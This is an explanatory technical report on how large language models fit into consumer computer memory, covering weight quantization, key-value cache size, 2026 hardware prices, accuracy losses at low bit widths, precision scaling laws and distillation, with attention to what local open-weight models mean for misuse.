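# How much AI capability fits in a consumer computer's memory, and what that means for safety

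## What has to fit in a consumer computer's memory?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly all of it consists of numbers called weights (also called parameters). During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers over trillions of words of text until the predictions are good. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To produce each token, the computer works through the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process, several hundred times for a page-long answer.

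Everything a model learned in training, from French grammar to good programming habits, is stored in the numbers called its weights, so anyone with the weights file and a machine able to run it has the model. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep the weights of their main models private. Users of these closed models send text to servers run by the company or a partner and get text back, and the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse or close accounts. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are usually closed. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Once one of these open-weight models is on a private computer, its developer can't monitor it or take it back.

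For someone who wants to run a capable model in private, then, the obstacle is hardware, and above all memory.

### From parameters to gigabytes

The memory a model's weights take up follows from two numbers:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each of a model's weights in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters, a popular size for home use, needs 54 GB, which is more memory than any consumer graphics card has. Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 13.5 GB. Each weight can then take only 16 different values instead of 65,536, but the model still works, with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss grows when weights are stored in fewer than 4 bits.

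This report often refers to two larger models from Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical home model | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.75 GB |
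| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 160 GB | 80 GB |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | about 377 GB | about 188 GB |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a row because Z.ai made the newer model from the older one purely by post-training, the further training that follows a model's first, general stage. Post-training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so GLM-5.3 needs no more memory than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scores 60 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 53 for GLM-5.2. Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to fit more ability into the same space.

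Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Most 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for every small block of weights, and the people who prepare the files usually leave the most sensitive parts of the model at 8 or 16 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists actual sizes. Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes 15 GB at 4 bits, while the formula gives 13.5 GB. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would take 71 GB if every weight were stored at 2 bits. A programmer who goes by antirez made the version that fits on a laptop, which keeps most of the weights at about 2 bits and the rest at 8, and takes 80.8 GB.

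The gap between calculated and actual size can be wider. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and should need 408 GB at 4 bits, but it occupies about 493 GB, or 4.8 bits per weight, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. A fair rule of thumb is to add 10 to 20 percent to the formula's answer, which would bring GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits to between 176 and 192 GB.

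Outsiders can seldom calculate how much memory a closed model's weights need, because developers rarely publish parameter counts. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model that size would take up 900 GB.

### Why the memory has to be fast

A disk large enough for any of these files costs far less than the same amount of memory. The trouble is that the computer has to read the weights afresh for every token, so the rate at which the memory delivers data (its bandwidth) caps the rate at which text appears:

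tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 40 GB as a 4-bit file. On a 2024 MacBook Pro, the memory bandwidth of 546 GB per second limits this model to just under 14 tokens a second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12 in practice. A desktop computer's ordinary main memory delivers about 90 GB per second, which allows about two tokens a second. A fast solid-state drive, at around 10 GB per second, would take four seconds per token. The post treats five tokens a second as the slowest usable speed.

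People run models that are too big for their fast memory by offloading, which means keeping part of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and accepting the delay. Offloading even a small part can slow the model a lot. Suppose the 40 GB model runs on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming graphics card, whose 32 GB of memory delivers about 1,790 GB per second. If all 40 GB could fit, the cap would be roughly 45 tokens a second. With 30 GB on the card and 10 GB in ordinary memory, reading the card's share takes 17 milliseconds and reading the rest takes 111, so moving a quarter of the weights off the card lowers the cap to below 8 tokens a second, a drop of more than four fifths.

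All of this assumes a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. Many of the larger open-weight models now use a mixture of experts instead. Most of the network consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. The weights used to produce one token are called the active parameters. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and it produced 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop where the dense model produced 8 to 12.

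A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all of its parameters, not only the active ones. The router chooses experts for every token in each layer, and nobody can know its choices before the text exists. Over a few paragraphs, the model uses most of its experts. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter the machine reads about 20 GB per token, but the full 377 GB has to be quickly accessible.

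The design does make slower memory and disks more usable. At 20 GB per token, ordinary memory at 90 GB per second would allow four or five tokens a second, though few desktops have the 400 GB needed. Running the same model from a disk would take about two seconds per token, which is too slow for conversation but perhaps acceptable for a job left running overnight.

### Memory for the running text

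Besides the weights, the machine has to hold a record of the text so far. For every token, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which enter into the computation of all later tokens. The software saves them so as not to compute them again, and this store is the key-value cache. In the standard design its size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

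The 2 stands for the key and the value. Key-value heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. For a model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one token takes 262,144 bytes. A text of 32,768 tokens, perhaps 25,000 English words, takes about 8.6 GB (1 GB is a billion bytes here and in the rest of these calculations).

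An 8 GiB cache is large for a small machine. A 15 GB model on a 16 GB card leaves almost no room for the cache. On a 32 GB card it leaves 17 GB, enough for about 65,000 tokens if the model has the same shape as the example. The cache grows in proportion to the text, so a model of this shape would need 262 GB for a million tokens, the most that GLM-5.3 accepts. Developers of models for long texts therefore try to shrink the cache. The example model keeps it small by using only 8 key-value heads. With 64, as an older design might have had, the cache would take 64 GiB instead of 8 GiB. Other models compress the keys and values, and users can quantize the cache as well as the weights.

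This matters when a model works as an agent, because the running text then includes every file it has opened and the output of every command it has run. Someone who asks short questions will hardly notice it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that generation on 128 GB laptops slows by 30 to 50 percent once the text passes about 10,000 tokens, and that the larger mixture-of-experts models become marginal past 64,000.

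### What the machines hold and what they cost

When Epoch AI compared home models with the frontier, it set the consumer limit at a single RTX 5090, which it priced at under $2,500. The card now costs far more, and private buyers can get machines with many times its memory. It makes more sense to use four memory budgets: up to 16 GB, 24–32 GB, 128 GB, and 256 GB or more. The table splits the largest budget in two because the price jumps sharply within it. The sizes for the two GLM models are calculated with the formula, so real files would be somewhat bigger.

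| Memory | Example machine | Price in 2026 | A model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 GB | Radeon RX 9060 XT graphics card | $449 earlier in the year | Gemma 4 26B at 4 bits (14 GB), with little room for text |
| 24–32 GB | RTX 5090 graphics card | about $6,000 or more | Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits (15 GB) |
| 128 GB | MacBook Pro with M5 Max; Nvidia DGX Spark | about $7,550; about $6,000 | GLM-5.3 Flash at 2 bits (80 GB) |
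| 256 GB | Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | about $9,500 | GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits (160 GB) |
| 512 GB | Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | $22,299 | GLM-5.2 at 4 bits (about 377 GB) |

In a conventional desktop, the graphics card has its own memory, which is very fast but fairly small. Gaming cards have at most 32 GB. Apple's computers and the DGX Spark, a small desktop from Nvidia, instead have unified memory, a single pool shared by the processor and the graphics unit. A model can use most of this pool, but the operating system and other programs need the rest. By default, macOS reserves about a quarter of a large pool, though the owner can change this. For the current Mac Studio, Apple (2026) reports memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second for the M5 Max chip, with up to 128 GB of memory, and 1.2 TB per second for the M5 Ultra, with up to 512 GB. Both have less bandwidth than the RTX 5090, but a mixture-of-experts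 model reads so little data per token that this often makes no practical difference.

Unified memory also costs much less per gigabyte than graphics card memory. At the prices in the table, a gigabyte costs at least $185 on the RTX 5090, about $59 on the 128 GB MacBook Pro, and about $37 on the 256 GB Mac Studio. The MacBook figure is based on *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out The New OLED MacBook* (Adorno, 2026), which prices the 16-inch model with every upgrade at $14,549. It leaves out $7,000 of that price, which is for extra storage that a language model does not need. The prices for the DGX Spark and the 256 GB Mac Studio come from the blog post *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026). The Mac Studio price matches Apple's list prices as TechRadar reports them ($5,499 for the cheapest M5 Ultra plus $4,000 for the memory). *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB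 of RAM* (Miller, 2026) confirms the $22,299 price of the 512 GB model.

A buyer can get more memory by linking machines. Apple supports clusters of Mac Studios that pool their memory over a cable. Muse Spark Open needs such a cluster because its 493 GB plus working memory exceeds what a single machine has. Meta's setup guide offers a choice of two 512 GB machines for about $44,600 or four 256 GB machines for about $38,000. Some private buyers could afford that, but a cluster at those prices is barely a consumer computer.

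The 128 GB budget is the most memory Apple has offered in a laptop since the M3 Max chip of November 2023, and the October 2026 laptops did not raise that limit. Any AI capabilities such a laptop has gained over those three years come almost entirely from changes in the AI models.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, after falling from year to year for most of the history of computing. A forecast made in 2024 might reasonably have assumed that 256 GB would soon be ordinary in a home computer. TechRadar reports an estimate by the market research firm IDC that memory costs rose about 350 percent in a year. That figure is second-hand, but Apple's prices also rose steeply, and Tim Cook, then its chief executive, spoke in July of "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing". In March 2025 a Mac Studio with 512 GB cost $9,499, and the upgrade from 96 GB to 512 GB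 cost $9.62 per added gigabyte. The same upgrade now costs $37.26 per gigabyte. In the interim, Apple withdrew the 512 GB option in March 2026 and the 256 GB option by May, and for some months a new Mac Studio with the top chip came with at most 96 GB.

Laptops were affected less. In March, the top MacBook Pro, with 128 GB of memory and 8 TB of storage, cost $7,349, according to 9to5Mac. In October, a laptop with the same amount of memory, 2 TB of storage and a better screen cost about the same.

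Graphics card prices rose the most. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and has never sold for less (Tom's Hardware, *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, 2026). Its median price was $4,299 in June. The lowest online price was $5,199 in early September, and by mid-September only third-party sellers had the card, at $6,500 to $9,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). When stock returned, the cheapest air-cooled cards still cost at least three times the launch price (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). Cheaper cards also rose in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price in ten countries, found a 35 percent increase in three months. In the United States, the entry-level RTX 5050, with 8 GB, went from $310 to $420 between September and October.

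So fewer new buyers than a year ago can run a model that fits in 32 GB, although people who bought before the shortage still have their machines.

Judging by what shops sell, most people's computers fall in the smallest memory budget, often at the bottom of it. Mainstream graphics cards have 8 or 16 GB. The cheapest MacBook Pro in March, a laptop for professionals, had 16 GB and cost $1,699. Even the M6, the newest standard chip in the line, supports at most 32 GB, according to MacRumors' *MacBook Pro*. A 16 GB laptop running an operating system and a browser may have 10 GB left for a model, which is enough for about 14 billion parameters at 4 bits and a moderate amount of text. An 8 GB card holds around 8 billion parameters.

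The typical machine is the right measure of how many people could run a model on hardware they already own. It is a poor measure of who could misuse one, because someone intent on misuse can buy a bigger machine. In September, jyn estimated that the hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 Flash at home costs $5,000 to $15,000, which is a lot for a household but little for a criminal group.

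## How much does a model lose when it is stored in fewer bits?

GLM-5.3 Flash fits on a 128 GB laptop at 2 bits per weight and on a 256 GB desktop at 4 bits, but the 2-bit version performs worse. A model loses almost no capability at 8 bits and little on most tasks at 4 bits. At 3 bits, it does noticeably worse on hard problems. At 2 bits, results range from a useful model to one that produces nonsense, depending on the compression method.

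### Rounding, step by step

Quantization software splits each layer's weights into small groups, often of 64 or 128, and treats every group separately. In its simplest form it does the following:

1. Find the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs.
2. Divide that weight by the highest whole number the format allows, which is 2^(b−1) − 1 for b bits: 7 at 4 bits and 1 at 2 bits. The result is the group's scale.
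3. Divide every weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Store the whole numbers, plus the scale once for the group.
5. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight back.

Take a group of five weights, the largest of which is 0.70. The scale is 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.70 at 2 bits.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Error | Stored at 2 bits | Restored | Error |
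|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.48 | −5 | −0.50 | 0.02 | −1 | −0.70 | 0.22 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The average error is 0.018 at 4 bits and 0.138 at 2 bits, almost eight times as much. At 2 bits, three of the five weights become zero. A "4-bit" file that stores a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights uses 4.25 bits per weight.

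Each bit removed does more damage than the one before. The gap between neighbouring values is 3 percent of the group's largest weight at 6 bits, 14 percent at 4 bits, 33 percent at 3 bits and 100 percent at 2 bits. To see how much error a network can tolerate, Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, added random noise to the weights and intermediate results of many networks. Accuracy typically fell halfway to chance once the noise reached between 10 and 80 percent of the typical size of the numbers. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest in each group is two and a half times the typical size, rounding causes an error of about 2 percent of a typical weight at 6 bits, 10 percent at 4 bits, 24 percent at 3 bits and 70 percent at 2 bits. The comparison is rough, but it shows why 6 bits is safe and 2 bits, with an error near the top of Tarawneh's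 range, is not.

Using the largest weight to set the scale is also wasteful when there are few bits. In the 2-bit example, lowering the scale from 0.70 to 0.50 makes the largest weight inaccurate but reduces the average error to 0.114. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (von Berg, Datres and colleagues, 2026) compared five rules for choosing the scale and found that the choice mattered a great deal at 2 and 3 bits but hardly at all at 6 bits or more. With Llama-3.1 8B at 3 bits, the largest-weight rule gave an average score of 47 percent on six tests, and the best rule gave 66 percent. When a random rotation was applied first to even out the sizes of the weights, the best rules reached 72 percent.

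### Compressing a finished model, or training it for low precision

Rounding a finished model's weights to fewer bits is called post-training quantization. GPTQ, a widely used method from 2022, improves on plain rounding by adjusting some weights to offset the rounding errors in others. It runs a small sample of text through the model and records each layer's inputs. It then rounds each layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the unrounded columns after each step to keep the layer's output on the sample as close as possible to the original.

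Methods that round each weight separately hit an "error wall" at 3 to 4 bits, according to *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026). Choosing the values of several weights jointly gives better results at 2 and 3 bits, but the resulting formats are hard to implement and speed the model up only a little. GSQ keeps the simpler format, which stores a whole number for each weight. It tries different whole numbers at random and gradually settles on those that best preserve the layer's output. On a 2-bit file of Qwen3 8B in a format popular with home users, this raised the average score on three hard tests from 50 to 56 percent.

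*CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI coding agents can compress models on their own. Each agent got a model, a memory limit, eight hours and one data-centre graphics card. At 16 bits, one of the models, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 74 percent on a mix of school mathematics, short programs and trivia. With a limit of 8 GiB, about 2.5 bits per weight, it scored 5 percent when compressed with ordinary GPTQ and 69 percent when compressed by Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 12 GiB, about 3.8 bits per weight, GPTQ's version scored 46 percent and all six agents' versions scored at least 72 percent. The test had only 150 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between GPTQ and the agents is far too large to be chance. Across three models, 7 of the agents' 18 attempts at the tighter limits failed the final checks. Still, people no longer need to be experts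 in compression to fit a model onto a small machine.

The agents' versions used less memory but did not run faster. On the same card, the original 27B model produced 61 tokens a second, while Sonnet's 8 GiB version produced 23 because the software has to unpack the weights each time it uses them. A publicly released 2-bit-class file of the same model, with better-optimised software, produced 75 tokens a second.

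The alternative is quantization-aware training, which adapts the weights to rounding. The computer makes each prediction with rounded weights, then applies the correction to a full-precision copy and rounds that copy for the next step. Small corrections can add up in the copy until a weight rounds to the next whole number. The final model needs only the rounded weights.

Training a model after quantizing it takes more computing than post-training methods, but it can recover much of the accuracy they lose. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 2-bit versions of Qwen3 models write their own answers and trained them to match the probabilities the original model gave to each next token, a form of distillation. After preliminary calibration and 300 training steps, the 2-bit Qwen3 8B averaged 71 percent on nine tests, compared with 82 percent for the original and 3 percent for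 a 2-bit version made with GPTQ, a post-training method.

### What survives at each bit width

No one study covers every task at every bit width, so the table combines five. The reasoning results come from Zheng and colleagues and from *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026), both of which used Qwen3 models from 2025. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) covers small models from 2026 in eight languages. The results for agents come from *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026). Where a study compared several compression methods, the table gives the lowest and highest scores.

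| Task and model (scores in percent) | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 96 | – | – | 88–95 | 1–93 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 72 | – | – | 45–67 | 0–44 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 30B | 87 | – | 83–87 | 63–83 | – |
| Competition programming, Qwen3 8B | 74 | – | – | 56–69 | 0–55 |
| Exam questions in English, Gemma 4 E4B | 66 | – | 61 | – | – |
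| Exam questions in Arabic, Gemma 4 E4B | 49 | – | 37 | – | – |
| Customer-service agent, Gemma 4 31B | 67 | no clear change | 65 | – | – |
| Customer-service agent, Qwen3.6 27B | 96 | no clear change | 97 | – | – |
| Tool use in Polish, Bielik 11B | – | 81 | – | 72 | 4 |

Models stored in fewer bits lose the most on hard problems. The best 2-bit version of Qwen3 8B lost only 2 points on school mathematics but 28 on competition mathematics, where the answers are much longer. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, in which each token the compressed model generates becomes part of the text it continues from, so its output moves further and further from what the original would have produced.

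Larger models usually lose less when compressed. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the worst 4-bit version of Qwen3 30B lost 3 points in competition mathematics, which is one question out of 30. The 4B model lost 27 points with plain rounding to 4 bits, but better methods matched the original's score.

Models seem to lose little programming ability when stored at 4 bits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports little change in the final accuracy of agents that write Python code, run it and correct it. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9B Qwen 3.5 model completed 80 percent of its tasks at 4 bits and 81 percent at 16 bits. The 4-bit version needed about 6.5 GB.

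Models stored in fewer bits can lose more accuracy on long texts. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) covers five models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. At 8 bits they kept their accuracy regardless of input length, but at 4 bits they did worse as the input grew longer. Those models are now old, and the size of the effect may differ for current ones. The finding still matters for agents, which build up long texts as they work.

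Losses in other languages follow no simple pattern. In Soualhi's tests, the 4-bit version of Gemma 4 E4B lost 4 points in English and 11 in Arabic, while the similar-sized Qwen 3.5 4B lost nothing in English and 3 points in Arabic. The smaller Qwen 3.5 2B fell from 24 to 8 percent in Russian, which is worse than random guessing. These figures probably overstate the losses in home use, because Soualhi chose a rounding method that uses no sample text and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

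Models' performance as agents drops abruptly at the lowest precision. Prejzner gave three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters tasks that required several successive tool calls, with the requests in Polish and the tool descriptions in English. Between 3 and 2 bits, their scores fell from 72 to 4 percent, from 46 to 15 percent, and from 22 to 1 percent. At 2 bits, the 11B model mostly skipped the tools and made up an answer. These models were quantized after training in the ordinary way, without the retraining that kept Zheng and colleagues' 2-bit models working. None of the agent studies here tested a model above 11 billion parameters at 2 bits, so they don't show how well GLM-5.3 Flash would work as an agent on a 128 GB laptop.

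### Losses that a good score can hide

In the table, Gemma 4 31B scores 67 percent at 16 bits and 65 percent at 4, but the 4-bit version makes more errors along the way. In these tasks, the agent helps a telephone company's customer and can use only certain tools. Jang and colleagues found that at 16 bits, 20 percent of the agent's tool calls named a tool it didn't have, compared with 38 percent at 4 bits. The score hardly changed because the test allows ten failed calls before it ends an attempt, and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only attempts with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap between the two versions grew from 1 point to 17.

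Almost all the extra errors were of kinds the model already made at 16 bits. Qwen3.6 27B rarely made such errors at 16 bits and made hardly more at 4 bits. A model's error rate before compression therefore gives some warning of how much worse it will get, although another Gemma model with an equally high starting rate got only slightly worse. For misuse, the extra errors matter more when the task allows few mistakes. An agent can make up for them by retrying failed commands, unless its second mistake triggers an alarm.

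Other studies also find that agents can change at 4 bits even when their score stays steady. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that the coding model Devstral tried to use its tool in 42 percent of cases at 16 bits and in 21 to 27 percent at 4 bits. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises work by Dong and colleagues, who found that 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1 to 3 percent in tool use and workflow planning but by 10 to 15 percent in realistic applications. However, *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) reports that neither 8 nor 4 bits was consistently better for recovering from a tool failure. Depending on the prompt, one model's results ranged from 50 points better at 4 bits to 35 points better at 8.

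Compression can also make a model take longer to answer, which accuracy scores do not measure. Lian and colleagues found that compressed models often write more reasoning before they answer. With good methods at 4 bits, Qwen3 4B wrote roughly 5 to 12 percent more reasoning. At 3 bits, two of the four methods made it write almost four times as much as the original. The 4-bit version produced tokens faster than the original but took longer in total on one set of problems, 292 seconds compared with 285. Longer reasoning also uses more memory in the key-value cache, which offsets some of the memory saved by compression. Models stored at low precision also lose stored facts, which a later section covers.

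### More parameters or more bits?

The same amount of memory can hold a large model stored at few bits per weight or a smaller one stored at more. For years the standard choice was about 4 bits, which Dettmers and Zettlemoyer argued was the best use of memory in *The case for 4-bit precision* (2023). They studied models that answered directly, before long step-by-step reasoning became common.

A scaling law makes the trade-off precise. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, build on a proposal by Kumar and colleagues from 2024 and treat low precision as if it removed some of the model's parameters:

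L = A ÷ N′^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N′ = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and P is the average number of bits per weight. N′ is the effective number of parameters, meaning how many the model would need at full precision to do equally well. D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to experiments. α and β determine how quickly more parameters and more data reduce the loss, and γ determines how quickly extra bits stop helping. Maskey and colleagues found γ to be 3.32 for their best format, which gives the following values.

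| Bits per weight, including scales | Share of parameters that count | Effective size of a 27B model | Effective size of the largest model whose weights fit in 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 26.8 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 8.25 | 92% | 24.8 billion | 14.2 billion |
| 4.25 | 72% | 19.5 billion | 21.7 billion |
| 2.25 | 49% | 13.3 billion | 28.0 billion |
| 1.25 | 31% | 8.5 billion | 32.1 billion |

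A model gets worse when its parameters are stored in fewer bits, but within a fixed memory budget, the extra parameters that fit more than make up for the loss, all the way down to 1 bit per parameter. This result comes from a scaling law for models trained at low precision almost from the start, so it does not apply to compressing a model after training. The experiments behind the law used models of at most 3.9 billion parameters.

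Some researchers model the damage differently, as an extra error added to the loss. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how both descriptions can be right, though for a much simpler kind of model. Rounding to evenly spaced values, as in the worked example, reduces the effective number of parameters. Rounding to floating-point formats, whose values lie closer together near zero, leaves that number intact but still adds an error.

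Maskey and colleagues tested the prediction with three models whose weights each take about 7.8 GB: one with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. The low-bit models used K-means quantization, a clustering method that puts the allowed values where most of the weights lie instead of spacing them evenly. The algorithm assigns each weight to the nearest allowed value, moves each value to the average of the weights assigned to it, and repeats. On a test of programming from instructions, the 4, 12 and 31 billion parameter models scored 26, 36 and 43 percent, respectively. On school mathematics, they scored 28, 49 and 45 percent.

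The step from 16 bits to 4 brought most of the gain, and the step from 4 to 1 helped with code but not with everything. The developer also needs nearly eight times as much computing to train a 31B model as to train a 4B model on the same text. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) likewise finds that the best number of bits for a fixed memory falls as the training budget grows. Kumar and colleagues had put the optimum at about 6 bits, but they did not use K-means or separate scales for small groups of weights. If the 1-bit result holds for large models, it would greatly affect what home computers can run. A model with GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters would take about 118 GB at 1.25 bits per weight, close to the limit of a 128 GB laptop. But its developer would have to train it for that precision, because a user cannot get the same result by rounding the weights in a downloaded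 file.

For finished models, the old advice has held up for knowledge but less well for mathematics. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) compared about 1,700 combinations of model size, precision and reasoning length in the Qwen3 family, counting both the weights and the key-value cache toward memory use. On graduate-level science questions, 4 bits was generally the best use of memory. In competition mathematics, an 8B model at 8 bits beat a 14B model at 4 bits, which takes up about the same space, and a 14B model at 8 bits beat a 32B model at 4 bits. All the compressed models used GPTQ, and newer methods might narrow the gap.

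Below 3 bits, a larger model can score lower than a smaller one stored in more bits, even when the larger model's file is bigger. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B at 3 bits averaged 76 percent, while Qwen3 8B at 2 bits averaged 71 percent with a file a third larger. With the method from *Any-Rate* (2026), the older Qwen2.5 3B scored 25 percent on school mathematics at 2.5 bits and 4 percent at 2 bits. Very large models seem to lose less. Zhong and colleagues tested a public file of Qwen3.5 122B with about 2.3 bits per weight, and it scored 83 percent on their 150 questions. The uncompressed Qwen3.8 27B scored 74 percent, though it needs over 50 percent more memory.

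So a buyer should generally choose the largest model that fits at about 4 bits, and go down to 3 bits only with a good compression method. Using 2 bits is risky, though less so for larger models. On a 128 GB laptop, the choice might be between GLM-5.3 Flash at 2 bits and Qwen3.5 122B at 5 bits, which needs nearly as much memory. GLM-5.3 Flash, the larger model, is probably better for short questions, but Qwen3.5 122B may well be better for a long task with many tool calls.

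## How much can a small model learn from a large one?

Unlike quantization, which shrinks an existing model, distillation trains a small model (the student) to do what a larger one (the teacher) does. A developer can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, or simply train it on text the teacher has written.

### Probabilities or text

In ordinary training, the loss at each point in a text depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Matching probabilities makes every token in the vocabulary count:

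loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) also describes a temperature setting that flattens both sets of probabilities, but its best students were trained with that setting switched off, as it is here.

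Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The last two columns show how strongly, and in which direction, one training step pushes the student's score for each word. The push is the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push in ordinary training, if the text continues "mat" | Push in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
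| mat | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| sofa | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| moon | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.30 |

The student's loss is 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 0.916 = 1.20, and matching the teacher exactly would reduce it to 0.90. The student's probability for "sofa" is already too low, and ordinary training lowers it further, whereas distillation raises it because the teacher's probabilities reflect the fact that cats also sit on sofas.

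This requires all of the teacher's probabilities, so the developer generally needs the teacher's weights. The developer can instead train the student on the teacher's text, which requires only its answers. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards answers that a check shows to be wrong, and trains the student on the rest in the ordinary way. If the teacher completes the sentence a hundred times, it will write "mat" about 60 times and "sofa" about 30, so the average push is the same as in the last column, though reaching it takes more text.

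### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known demonstration dates from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company also used 800,000 samples generated with R1 to train six existing open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. These models were trained only on the text of the samples and got no further training. The table shows five of them, with memory calculated from the formula in the first section and scores in percent.

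| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 0.75 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B student | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14B student | 7 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B student | 16 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70B student | 35 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 16 GB | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
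| R1, the teacher | 336 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student has a twentieth of the parameters of its teacher and reached about nine tenths of the teacher's score in each subject. The 70B student was hardly better, but the two students also had different base models, Llama for the 70B and Qwen for the 32B.

In the reinforcement learning row, a 32B model tried mathematics, programming and science problems by itself for more than 10,000 training steps, and the software reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. DeepSeek had trained R1's reasoning this way, but the small model gained much less from it than from R1's text. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions a model already sometimes finds. In DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7B model and a 16B mixture of experts, the answers got longer and more repetitive without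 getting more accurate. A student trained on R1's text gets worked solutions it would rarely have found by itself. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve the students further.

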